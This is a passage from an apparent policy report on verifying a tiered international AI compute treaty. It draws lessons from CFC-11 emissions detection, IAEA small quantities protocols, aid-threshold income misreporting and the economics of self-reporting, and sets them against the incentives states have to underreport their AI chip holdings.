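Eritrea's correction of 21 tonnes left it 4 tonnes below its limit, and Mozambique's figure fell by almost half, to just under its limit. This pattern is weak evidence of cheating, although it looks suspicious. Countries that report consumption above a limit have to explain themselves, so honest overreporting tends to come to light, but nobody may ever question a country that mistakenly reports too little. Reviewers could learn more by also checking the import records behind a few low reports.

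Countries can also ask to change their limits. Nigeria's reported HFC consumption for 2024 was 24.0 million tonnes, above its limit of 15.2 million. The committee had recommended revising the base-period data used to set that limit, which would raise the limit to 25.0 million and put Nigeria in compliance.

### What the air showed

Countries reported that CFC-11 production was close to zero from 2006 onwards, and the worldwide ban took full effect in 2010. But in May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had been rising since about 2012.

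They could tell because CFC-11 lasts for decades and spreads through the whole atmosphere. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere breaks it down at a fairly well-known rate, about one part in 57.5 each year. Measurements at remote stations give the total amount in the air, and the emissions follow from a simple balance:

emissions = amount broken down + change in the amount in the air

The air held about 5.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the mid-2010s, and about 94,000 tonnes of it broke down each year. Without new emissions, the total would have fallen by that amount each year, so if it fell by only 27,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 67,000 tonnes. Montzka and colleagues used a more detailed model and estimated that emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 from 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

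The increase in emissions did not by itself prove new production, because old foam still contained more than a million tonnes of CFC-11 and was slowly leaking it. But for these leaks to explain the measurements, the share escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years, and there was no sign of that. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere were a more serious alternative, but in the team's simulations they could account for at most half of the apparent increase.

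Other measurements suggested a new source. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, as it would if northern emissions had risen. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

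A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the increase to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded spikes of CFC-11 as polluted air passed over them, and those spikes grew after 2012, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The researchers used weather data to simulate where the air had come from. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, at least 40% to 60% of the global increase.

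The source of the rest is uncertain. The team found no significant increase in other regions with suitable measurements, but large parts of the world, as The Conversation (2019) notes, have no stations close enough to detect one. The article also reports that Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal factories.

By 2019, CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about 5,000 tonnes a year, slightly below their level before the rise. Production had probably begun to fall in 2017 or 2018. Up to 112,000 tonnes of additional CFC-11 may remain in the region's foam and equipment, so the factories probably made far more than atmospheric measurements had detected.

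None of this shows that the Chinese government knowingly filed a false report, since illegal factories also hide from their own government. Either way, the national figures were incomplete, and no one could tell this from the paperwork.

The illegal production would not have changed China's class either. The 7,000 tonnes come to 0.005 kilograms for each of China's 1.4 billion people, a sixtieth of the old limit.

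### Does compute have an atmosphere?

Air measurements work as a check because they don't depend on anyone's declaration. A government can refuse inspectors, but it can't stop its CFC-11 from drifting past an observatory in another country. Compute has no real equivalent, because a training run leaves nothing that spreads around the world and can be sampled years later. Data centres draw power and give off heat, which may reveal a large site to someone already looking in the right place, but worldwide power totals are of little use. AI chips need 10 gigawatts, only about 0.3% of the world's electricity, and a hidden site of 20,000 H100-equivalents would use around 0.2% of those 10 gigawatts.

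The nearest substitute is the supply of chips. Few companies can make advanced ones, so a treaty body could calculate how many should exist:

chips in existence = chips made − chips scrapped

Suppose manufacturers' records show that they have made 15 million H100-equivalents and owners have scrapped half a million. If all states together declare 13.9 million, 600,000 are missing. As with CFC-11, the total would reveal the gap but not which country or countries held the missing chips, so no state could change tier on this evidence alone. But reviewers would know that some declarations were incomplete, and they could start tracing serial numbers.

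The balance could also work much faster than the atmospheric one, because chipmakers could report their output every month. Emissions of CFC-11 rose for about five years before anyone published the finding, and locating the main source took another year.

However, companies and governments would supply these records and could falsify them. Victor describes American customs officers finding import papers that passed off newly made chemicals as recycled ones, which were exempt. An owner could similarly report working chips as scrapped. The check would be weakest for a state that makes its own chips, such as China. If such a state left 200,000 chips out of both its production report and its declaration of holdings, the two sides of the balance would still match.

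## Nuclear safeguards: lighter checks for states that say they hold little

In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, introduced lighter checks for a class of states that did not have to report what they held. It kept this rule for three decades, and a few states were still under it in 2025. Countries in the Montreal Protocol's lighter class, by contrast, still had to report their consumption every year.

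Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. A state under full safeguards keeps accounts of its uranium, plutonium and thorium, reports changes, and lets inspectors check the accounts against the material. That is a lot of work for a country whose only uranium is the shielding in a hospital's radiotherapy machine. The IAEA therefore offered such countries a small quantities protocol, an addition to the agreement that suspended most of the procedures, including routine inspections.

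### The limits, and who applied them

To qualify for the lighter checks, a state had to keep its nuclear material within the limits in the IAEA's model safeguards agreement and have none of it in a "facility", such as a reactor or an enrichment plant.

| Material | Most a state could hold |
|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium together, weighted by enrichment | 1 kg |
| Natural uranium, and depleted uranium above 0.5% enrichment | 10 tonnes |
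| Depleted uranium at or below 0.5% enrichment | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Enrichment is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The weighting works like the conversion of chips into H100-equivalents. Below 20% enrichment, a quantity of uranium counts as

weight × 5 × enrichment²

so 80 kg of power-station fuel at 5% counts as 1 kg. At 90%, which is suitable for a bomb, 1.1 kg is enough to reach the limit.

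The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kg of plutonium, so the plutonium limit is well below what a bomb would need. The natural uranium limit has no such margin, because the agency treats 10 tonnes as enough for one bomb after processing. That processing would take a reactor or an enrichment plant, so the condition about facilities matters as much as the quantity limits.

The limits also depend on which material counts toward them. Namibia is one of the world's largest uranium producers but still has a small quantities protocol, because the detailed rules do not cover uranium until it is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel.

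In practice, each government decided for itself whether it met the conditions. The IAEA's board of governors approved the protocol, but the agency could not demand an initial report of a state's nuclear material or verify one, according to *IAEA Board Seeks Strengthened Safeguards* (2005). The protocol suspended the procedures that would have shown whether a state qualified for it. Legally, a state that acquired 15 tonnes of natural uranium lost its exemption at once, just as a model enters the EU's upper class regardless of what its developer reports. But the IAEA would probably have learned of the uranium only if the government reported it.

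The original text also required only six months' notice before nuclear material entered a facility. A government could plan and build a reactor and stay in the lighter class, as long as it brought in no fuel.

### The 2005 revision

The agency first described these problems in its safeguards report for 2003, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the board it could either ask states to give up their protocols or rewrite the standard text. In June 2005 the board agreed that the protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system, and on September 20 it chose to rewrite the text. The IAEA announced that 76 states had a protocol in force at the time of the revision.

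The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) sets out the new version, which keeps 30 articles of the agreement's detailed rules in force.

| | Original protocol | Revised protocol | Full safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial report of nuclear material | Suspended | Required | Required |
| Notice of a new facility | Six months before nuclear material arrives | When the government decides to build or authorise it | When the government decides to build or authorise it |
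| Inspections | Suspended | Allowed | Routine |
| State with an empty or planned facility | Could qualify | Cannot qualify | Not applicable |

The revised protocol is still much lighter than full safeguards. A state can file one combined report a year on its imports and exports, and the agency has a right to inspect but no routine schedule of visits. Most importantly, inspectors can now test the claim that qualifies a state for these lighter checks.

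The exemption lasts "until such time as" the state exceeds a limit or decides to build a facility, so it ends without a vote. The construction condition is useful because it takes effect years before there is any material to weigh. The state must notify the agency well before exceeding a limit or as soon as it decides to build, whichever comes first.

The board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one. The head of the agency had to exchange letters with each of them, according to an IAEA letter in the Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad. The Holy See agreed six days after the date of the agency's letter, while Cabo Verde took almost 17 years, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Small Quantities Protocols* (2023). States that had not yet agreed in May 2023 included Fiji, Bhutan, Myanmar and Yemen.

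On June 30, 2025, 86 states had the revised text and 13 had the original, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The number with the revised text has probably risen since, because Guinea and Somalia brought new safeguards agreements into force in 2026.

The IAEA states each year whether a country's nuclear material has remained in peaceful use, but it no longer does so for states on the original text. The IAEA reported that for 2024 it drew a conclusion for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and that the other 15 were all on the original text. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, which the EU delivered in June 2026, confirms that the agency still draws no conclusion for such states. This is sensible when nobody can check a state's claim, because it doesn't accuse Fiji of anything or count Fiji's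 silence as evidence of compliance.

### Saudi Arabia moves up

Most states with the original version of the small quantities protocol had almost nothing nuclear to inspect. Saudi Arabia was the main exception. The IAEA board approved its protocol in June 2005, the same month it agreed that the original text was a weakness, and the protocol came into force unrevised in 2009.

Saudi Arabia then began building a research reactor in Riyadh with an Argentine company, and satellite images from 2019 showed it close to completion. At about 30 kilowatts, the reactor is far too small to make a useful amount of plutonium. It still raised worries about what might follow, because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had said that Saudi Arabia would develop nuclear weapons if Iran did, and the government eventually wanted to enrich uranium. But the country could remain under the protocol because the reactor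 had no fuel in it, as Dawn reported in 2023.

On September 8, 2020, the IAEA wrote to Saudi Arabia and 27 other states about their protocols. Countries with a reactor under construction no longer qualified under the revised text, so Saudi Arabia's realistic alternative to its old protocol was full safeguards. Rafael Grossi, who now heads the agency, publicly urged the dozens of states with protocols to amend them or give them up, and the agency held talks with Riyadh for years, according to USAGM, the US government's broadcasting agency.

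In September 2023 the Saudi energy minister announced that the kingdom had decided to give up the protocol, but set no date. The kingdom made a formal request in July 2024, VOA reported. The change took effect on December 31, 2024, more than four years after the agency's letter and 15 months after the announcement. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2024) records the exchange of letters that brought it into effect.

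Saudi Arabia now has to report its nuclear material, keep accounts that inspectors can audit, supply design information for its facilities and accept routine inspections. The agency can check the reactor against its design before any fuel arrives.

No numerical threshold triggered the move, and the Saudi government had to agree to it. Loading fuel into the reactor would have ended the exemption automatically, so Saudi Arabia gave it up earlier than the old rule required. The IAEA lists Syria's protocol as terminated although Syria never formally gave it up, which shows that it ended automatically.

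Outside analysts give two explanations for the Saudi decision. *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), attributes it to the kingdom's plans for nuclear power. The Washington Institute's *Saudi Arabia Signals It Will Accept Stricter Nuclear Inspections* treats the 2023 announcement as a concession in talks on normal relations with Israel. Both could be right, and either way the kingdom had its own reasons to accept inspectors, which a state hiding something might not have.

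### What full safeguards still miss

Full safeguards mostly give inspectors access to what a state has declared. A separate agreement, the Additional Protocol, lets them inspect undeclared locations at short notice. Saudi Arabia has not signed it, and in July 2026 it reached a deal with the United States that would allow it to enrich uranium without the protocol. *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA expects to get similar powers over enrichment and a few other sensitive activities.

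Syria was already under full safeguards, because of a small research reactor near Damascus, when it built another reactor at Deir ez-Zor without telling the IAEA. Israel bombed the building in 2007, and in 2011 the agency concluded that it had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. Routine inspections of the declared reactor could not have revealed the other one.

Even with the Additional Protocol, the agency takes years to conclude that a country has no undeclared nuclear material. According to the EU's June 2026 statement, the agency had reached that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements in force.

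### A minimum for states with little compute

States in the lowest tier of a compute treaty must still report enough, and allow enough access, for others to check that they belong there. If the treaty followed the revised nuclear protocol, a state that declares no large cluster might have to state what it holds, give early notice of construction, and give inspectors the right to visit.

The treaty would first have to define "large". The nuclear limit for plutonium is an eighth of the amount the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. A similar margin below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would limit unreported clusters to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so owners would have to report clusters of about 400 H100-equivalents or more. Running 400 H100s for a full year would reach only half the EU threshold.

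The comparison is loose, because a bomb needs a fairly fixed amount of plutonium, whereas better algorithms keep changing what developers can do with a given amount of compute. But it suggests a cut-off far below a tier boundary of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The burden on a poor country would be small, because 400 H100s cost about $12.5 million at 2025 prices, so most such countries would have few or no owners to ask.

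The state should begin with a complete inventory of its AI chips, including smaller clusters as far as its records allow. Later declarations can then be checked against a running account:

expected holdings = initial inventory + imports − exports − scrapped chips

Suppose a state starts with 2,000 H100-equivalents, imports 7,000 over three years and scraps 500. It should have 8,500, so if it declares 3,000, reviewers can ask about the missing 5,500. Without the initial inventory, they couldn't calculate the expected total, even with perfect import records. The state should also sign a declaration every year, even if it has nothing to declare.

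Annual declarations would be too slow for new data centres, since developers can build one in a few months. Following the nuclear rule, the treaty could require notice when a government authorises a building or its grid connection. If the planned site would take the state over the tier boundary, the state could move up a tier before any chips arrived. Kenya, for example, would move up when officials approved a stage at Olkaria large enough to cross the boundary. A press announcement would not trigger the move. If the developer abandoned the project, the state would need a quick way to return to the lower tier.

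Access is the hardest part to design, because a state that declares no clusters gives inspectors no locations to visit. Suppose the lowest tier has 150 states, and inspectors visit 30 chosen at random each year. Each state has a 20% chance of a visit in any year and about a 67% chance of at least one visit over five years. The visits would take a manageable 330 inspector-days a year if they matched the chemical inspectors' average of 11 inspector-days each.

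If a state has 40 large electricity users and inspectors visit only one of them, they have a 0.5% chance per year of finding a data centre disguised as a factory. Random visits would therefore rarely find one, and inspectors would need leads, such as a supplier's record of a shipment, a tip from an employee, or a factory that uses power steadily day and night but ships no goods.

They would also need a right to follow those leads to undeclared sites, which is close to what Saudi Arabia has declined to accept in the Additional Protocol. A right limited to sites that draw more than 5 megawatts might be easier to agree on. That is enough power for about 4,500 H100-equivalents, at the power use implied by Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI. The government could try to settle the question with electricity bills and photographs before it had to let anyone in. The 5-megawatt threshold would leave clusters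 of between 400 and 4,500 H100-equivalents dependent on reports and import records, and this gap would widen as chips became more efficient.

The drafters will probably get some of these numbers wrong, so they should make the minimum easy to change. Lighter status could expire every five years unless a state accepted the current rules. The IAEA wrote to Cabo Verde in December 2005, and the country accepted the revised text of the agency's old protocol in September 2022. If the old protocol had worked this way from the date of that letter, Cabo Verde would have had to choose between the revised text and full safeguards by the end of 2010.

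## When underreporting pays

Saudi Arabia gave up its lighter nuclear checks when it had its own reasons to accept inspectors. A government without such reasons would have less incentive to accept stricter checks. If it holds 104,000 H100-equivalents and the upper tier starts at 100,000, it can declare the true figure and take on the extra duties, sell 5,000 and lawfully stay in the lower tier, or keep all its chips and falsely declare 98,000.

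The false declaration would leave out less than 6% of the state's chips. A state with 300,000 chips would have to leave out two-thirds of them to get the same benefit, and many more people could notice. Reviewers should therefore expect states whose true totals are slightly above the boundary to be the most tempted to underreport.

### The basic condition

Underreporting pays when

gain from the lower tier > chance of detection × penalty

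The gain from underreporting is that the state avoids all the burdens of the upper tier, such as delays to training runs and inspectors in its data centres. The penalty is everything the state would lose if caught, including its reputation. The condition is a simple version of the one economists use to study crime and regulation. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) surveys this field.

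If a state gains 10 from underreporting and the penalty is 40, in the same unit, the chance of detection has to exceed 25% to deter it. At 20%, the expected penalty is only 8, so the state still benefits from underreporting.

The chance of detection needed to deter underreporting falls a little, to just over 20%, if a state that is caught also has to give back what it gained, for example by paying for the inspections it avoided. The state then keeps the 10 only if it goes undetected. The EU's rule that a model's extra duties apply retroactively from the day it met the condition tends to have a similar effect.

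Chemical weapons inspectors visit about 3% of the plants in their largest group each year. If an AI treaty relied only on inspections at that rate, and inspectors never missed a false figure, the penalty would have to exceed 33 times the gain to deter underreporting. If they missed half of the false figures, it would have to exceed 67 times the gain. Repeating the inspections every year wouldn't help, because the state would also collect the gain every year. Few governments would sign a treaty with penalties that large, so most of the deterrence would have to come from other sources of information, such as suppliers' records and whistleblowers.

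Nobody can measure these quantities for a real government, and its choice to underreport depends on its own guesses about them. A government that overrates its ability to keep a secret may lie even when the true odds are against it.

### Easier terms for those who report themselves

A regulator can encourage honesty by treating those who report more leniently, instead of punishing dishonesty more harshly. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which the authorities catch only some of the people who cause harm.

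A factory that spills chemicals into a river and faces a 25% chance of a fine of 40 has an expected fine of 10. If the law charges slightly less than 10 to any factory that reports its own spill, the factory does better by reporting. A spill still costs it almost as much as before, so it has nearly the same reason to be careful. Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages. The authorities save the cost of finding those who report, and those who report face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

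Owning 104,000 H100-equivalents would not be an offence under a tiered treaty. The nearest equivalent to the reduced fine would be lighter initial duties in the upper tier for states that declare they have crossed the boundary. The treaty could phase in their inspections over a year and cover part of the cost, while a state that reviewers moved up would take on all the duties at once. If this reduced the burden of honest reporting from 10 to 6, a penalty of 40 would deter underreporting at any detection chance above 15%.

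The treaty could also waive the penalty for a state that corrects an old declaration before anyone questions the figure. Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments could correct their figures even after reviewers had found the errors, so they had little reason to report accurately the first time.

Easier terms also have a drawback. The upper tier exists because large holdings are risky, and delaying inspections by a year leaves those holdings unchecked for that year.

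The model fits states poorly in other ways. A regulator can fine a factory, and the factory can't withdraw from the law. A treaty body usually needs its members' agreement to impose a penalty, which took more than seven years in Syria's case. The right to withdraw also limits how large a penalty can be. If a state would lose 15 by leaving the treaty, it would leave before it accepted a penalty of 40. The effective penalty is therefore 15, and deterring a gain of 10 takes a detection chance above 67%. If the state would lose less than 10 by leaving, no detection rate would deter it.

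Members could make leaving less attractive by refusing to sell chips to outsiders. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a regime that would by default bar transfers of AI chips to buyers outside it. This would be a serious threat to a country that imports all its chips, but much less of one to a country that can make its own.

### When states want the upper tier

Negotiators might offset the upper tier's burdens with privileges to persuade large states to join. Its members might get more votes on the treaty's rules or easier access to advanced chips. Some governments would also value being officially listed as an AI power. A state with 93,000 H100-equivalents might then prefer to declare 101,000.

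Overreporting is easier to expose than underreporting, because inspectors can ask to see the chips. But a government could still count chips on order or old chips that nobody uses, and an official who wanted a high total might sincerely believe that the rules allowed it.

Drafters could in theory use privileges to offset the incentive to underreport. If the upper tier's duties are a burden of 10 to a state and its privileges are worth 9, the state gains only 1 by underreporting, and a penalty of 40 deters it at any detection chance above 2.5%. Even the chemical inspectors' 3% would be enough. But governments would value the privileges differently. Extra votes might matter little to the United States and a great deal to a middle-sized country, so a package that made the United States indifferent between tiers could lead the middle-sized country to overreport.

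Economic statistics offer evidence that governments exaggerate when it suits them. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures with satellite records of night-time light, since governments can't alter those records. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, even after allowing for many other differences between countries. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%.

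### Income figures near an aid threshold

Foreign aid is a closer parallel to a tier boundary. The International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that helps the poorest countries, offers grants and cheap loans. Since 1987, a main test of eligibility has been whether a country's income per person is below a cutoff. *Income Thresholds and Aid Responses* (Knack, Xu and Zou, 2013) reports that the cutoff started at $580 and had risen with inflation to $1,195 by 2011.

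Countries have a large incentive to stay below the income threshold, because other donors also cut their aid when a country crosses it. Galiani, Knack and Xu found that aid as a share of national income falls by about 59% on average after a country crosses the threshold. The income figures come from national accounts, which governments compile themselves.

Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, looked for signs that governments had taken advantage of this. If governments report honestly, about as many countries should appear just below the cutoff as just above it. If some underreport their income, too many will appear just below and too few just above. Because statisticians often revise income figures years later, Kerner and colleagues examined both early figures from old printed editions of the World Bank's atlas and heavily revised ones from the Bank's current database.

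The early figures showed a pattern consistent with deliberate underreporting, but only in countries that relied heavily on aid. The pattern appeared under different statistical methods, though it depended somewhat on which countries were in the sample. It did not appear in the revised figures.

An earlier study by Knack and colleagues found no significant bunching of countries just below the cutoff. It used revised income data from the World Bank's database, in which Kerner and colleagues also found no bunching, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

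The evidence for manipulation is suggestive at best. It shows a pattern across countries and can't identify any government that lied. Only 35 countries crossed the cutoff from below between 1987 and 2010, so a few of them could affect the result. The difference between the two versions of the data is still a concern for a treaty with automatic tiers, because an automatic rule would act on the early figures. A correction three years later couldn't undo a training run that had gone uninspected.

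An unpublished version of the night-light study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2018), adds evidence from the same aid cutoff. Among countries initially poor enough for aid, autocracies exaggerated their output only after their income passed it. This fits the idea that the direction of misreporting depends on what a government can gain, since looking richer could cost a government aid money only while its country was below the cutoff.

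Martinez also found exaggeration in investment and public spending, which are the parts of output that rest on the government's own records. The exaggeration did not appear in exports and imports, which can be checked against trading partners' figures, or in private consumption, which can be checked against household surveys. By analogy, a state would find it harder to misreport imported chips than chips made and used at home. Unlike the pattern that Kerner and colleagues found, this exaggeration remained after governments revised their figures, so revisions cannot be relied on to correct it.

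Under the aid rules, a country normally has to stay above the cutoff for three consecutive years before it loses eligibility, according to *The double-edged effects of IDA aid on conflict and governance* (2025), from the Luxembourg research institute LISER. The delay protects countries from a single unusual year. If a compute treaty copied it and applied it automatically, a state could stay in the lower tier by understating its total once every three years. Using the highest figure from the last three years, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for some plants, would prevent this.

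There is little evidence that independent statistical offices prevent misreporting. Briviba, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Governments manipulate official Statistics*, compared official output figures with night-time light in 195 countries from 2013 to 2019. They found that neither press freedom nor the independence of the statistical office was linked to the size of the gap. Gaps were smaller in countries more open to trade and larger in those with more decentralised government. Briviba and colleagues warn that these are correlations, and night-time light is a rough measure of output, so the study could have missed a real benefit of independence.

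### What companies know and governments don't

A false national figure can start with companies, because officials depend on them for most of the numbers and outsiders can do little to fill the gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but the data centres it had identified housed only 15% of the total. Its search for data centres covered only large sites, and a government with legal powers could find out much more, though mainly by asking the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect declarations to bring most existing chips under a treaty's control, with detection used for the rest.

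The condition for underreporting applies to each owner separately, because each has its own gain and penalty. A company might understate its holdings to avoid inspections or to keep rivals from learning its plans. Suppose a state's 104,000 H100-equivalents belong to ten companies, and each underreports by 5%. The government adds up the reports, declares 98,800 and stays in the lower tier. Every official may have acted in good faith, much as the Chinese government may not have known about the factories making CFC-11.

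A government would have little reason to question figures that work in its favour. If the treaty punished only deliberate lies, officials would benefit from not checking. If it punished every error equally, a government that discovered a company's mistake might prefer to hide it. A better rule would require each government to audit a sample of compute owners and keep the results, and would treat failure to do so as a breach in itself. States with few trained officials would need outside auditors to comply.

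Local officials can distort the figures too. Briviba and colleagues cite research showing that Chinese county officials were more likely to overstate local output when they had a chance of promotion, and less likely when they were more accountable. A province competing for investment in AI might report a data centre as full when half of its racks were empty. The national total would then be too high, and the central government might not find out until inspectors arrived.

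### Honest reasons for secrecy

Some governments would withhold information even if they had no wish to break the rules. How much they must reveal depends on what the treaty counts. Baker and colleagues consider it highly sensitive to declare how developers use their compute, because the declarations would contain a company's most valuable property, its finished models and the methods behind them. A declaration of who owns which data centres is less directly useful to a competitor. This is another argument for basing tiers on holdings, although a rule based on holdings can miss an important training run.

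Ownership declarations are still sensitive if they include locations, since data centres have become military targets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes several attacks in 2026. In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, after Russia struck data centres in Ukraine. Yandex's supercomputers ran on American-designed chips that Russia will have trouble replacing.

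A government at war could reasonably refuse to hand over the addresses of its compute sites. It has less reason to withhold those of the largest commercial sites, because most are above ground and hard to hide, and an enemy probably already knows where they are. A declaration could still reveal which buildings hold the most valuable chips and which serve the armed forces.

Confidential submission would deal with part of the problem. The state would give its full list to the treaty body's inspectors and publish only its tier. Other governments could no longer check the list against their own intelligence, so they would have to trust the inspectors. The treaty body would also hold every member's list, and one theft would expose them all.

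Alternatively, a state could declare only a national total, perhaps rounded to the nearest 25,000. Rounding would help hide a small military fleet. But 90,000 and 110,000 would both round to 100,000, so the declaration wouldn't show which side of the boundary the state is on. Without a list of sites, inspectors would also have nowhere to visit.

Coded declarations are meant to commit a state to its figures without revealing them. The state writes an entry for each data centre, adds a long random number to it, and runs the result through a mathematical function that produces a short code. It publishes the codes and keeps the entries secret. Nobody can work out an entry from its code. When inspectors later choose a code, the state shows them the entry and the random number, and they run the function again. If the result matches the published code, the state has not changed the entry since it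 filed the declaration.

The state would therefore have to commit to its list before it knew which entries inspectors would open. If four of 40 coded entries are false, inspectors who open four at random and visit those sites have about a 36% chance of finding at least one false entry. That is above the 25% needed in the earlier example, and the state would have revealed only a tenth of its list.

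*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a system of this kind for warheads, to complement on-site inspections and other monitoring. A matching code proves only that the entry is unchanged, so inspectors still have to count the chips. A data centre the state left out has no code. Opening an entry reveals it permanently, so after enough rounds little of the list would remain secret.

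Special hardware might let a government prove what a data centre has been doing without showing inspectors everything inside. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states could fit such devices in some government and even military data centres. The devices would provide no information about secret data centres, or about ordinary ones that lack them.

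### Why a government might report truthfully

Even with these incentives, most declarations near a boundary may still be accurate. A government that keeps quiet about its chips can later claim that it misunderstood what it had to report, but that excuse is much less plausible once an official has signed a figure the government knows to be wrong. The treaty can also make a false declaration a breach in itself, so other members would not have to prove that the hidden chips did harm.

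Repeated declarations also make a lie harder to maintain, especially when holdings are growing fast. If the state with 104,000 H100-equivalents doubles its holdings every year and wants to keep declaring 98,000, it has to leave out 6,000 in the first year, 110,000 in the second and 318,000 in the third. Each declaration must also agree with the previous ones and with whatever suppliers and power companies have reported. A small understatement might keep a growing state in the lower tier for some months, but seldom for long. A state whose holdings had stopped growing, however, could repeat the same small lie every year.

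Reputation gives governments a reason to report honestly, because one caught lying about its chips will find it harder to get others to accept its word on missiles or trade. Honest reporting can also reduce the pressure on other states, which have less reason to fear falling behind if they can see their rivals keeping to the rules. But they can see this only if somebody checks the reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore pairs self-reporting with verification, so that governments need not rely on goodwill.

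Concern for reputation probably restrains governments with many agreements at stake more than isolated ones. Assad's government already faced sanctions and accusations of gas attacks while filing incomplete declarations, so one more finding against it would have changed few opinions.

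## From a reviewer's finding to a change of tier

A government thinking of underreporting has to consider the consequences if reviewers notice. In regimes that rely on self-reporting, these can range from a written recommendation to heavier duties.

| Regime | Subject of the report | Who reports | Who checks | What a bad finding can lead to | Does anyone have to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
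| EU AI Act | Compute used to train a model | Developers | European Commission | Extra duties, fines | Not for the duties; the Commission decides on fines |
| Kyoto Protocol | Yearly emissions | Developed countries | Foreign experts | Adjusted figure, loss of trading rights | For an adjustment, only if the country objects; for a suspension, ten elected individuals |
| Paris Agreement | Emissions and progress on pledges | Nearly all countries | Foreign experts | Recommendations | No, because obligations stay the same |
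| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemicals, plants and weapons | Members with something to declare | OPCW inspectors | Requests for corrections; for Syria, loss of voting rights | Member governments, for any penalty |
| Montreal Protocol | Production and trade of restricted chemicals | All members | UN secretariat, on paper | Loss of the lighter class | Conference of governments |
| Nuclear safeguards (revised small quantities protocol) | Nuclear material and planned facilities | States that hold little | IAEA inspectors | Full safeguards | No, once a state exceeds a limit or decides to build a facility |

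None of the five treaties lets reviewers change a state's legal class on their own. The nuclear limits and the EU threshold apply to the true quantity, so they need no vote, but reviewers often discover only part of that quantity. A compute treaty that acts on reviewers' findings therefore needs a rule for assigning a tier from incomplete evidence.

### Ways to use a finding

The simplest rule lets a declared figure stand until somebody challenges it. The treaty body could then place every state in a tier on the day the declarations arrive, and reviewers could concentrate on the few totals near the boundary. The rule fails if nobody is willing to challenge a figure, as seems to have happened with challenge inspections for chemical weapons.

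Reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol sent unresolved questions directly to the Compliance Committee, so no government had to accuse another. Under the UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), a government with corroborating information could also raise a question about another country. The committee first screened out questions that were trivial, ill-founded or poorly supported. A compute treaty would need a similar filter, because rivals could otherwise overwhelm each other with complaints.

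Alternatively, only figures that reviewers have checked could determine a state's tier. No state would then have to accept inspectors because of a typing error, and a state that disliked its tier could not complain that nobody had checked the figure. But the last reviewed figure would stay in force until the next review ended. A state whose compute was growing fast could therefore outgrow the lower tier long before it had to leave, and would have a reason to answer reviewers' questions slowly.

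The treaty could avoid much of this delay by making a change of tier wait for a review only when the declared figure favours the state. A government that declares 104,000 could move up at once, since few governments would overstate a figure to take on heavier duties unless the upper tier also brought privileges.

Kyoto's adjustments let reviewers replace a country's faulty figures with a cautious estimate, which removed the reward for keeping poor records. UNFCCC guidance told reviewers to replace only the faulty part of a calculation, use the same method if the problem came back, and explain how the country could fix it. Similarly, if a state counted its chips correctly but used the wrong conversion factor, reviewers of a compute declaration could correct the factor and keep the count. However, they need data to calculate from, and a tip about a hidden data centre may not provide enough.

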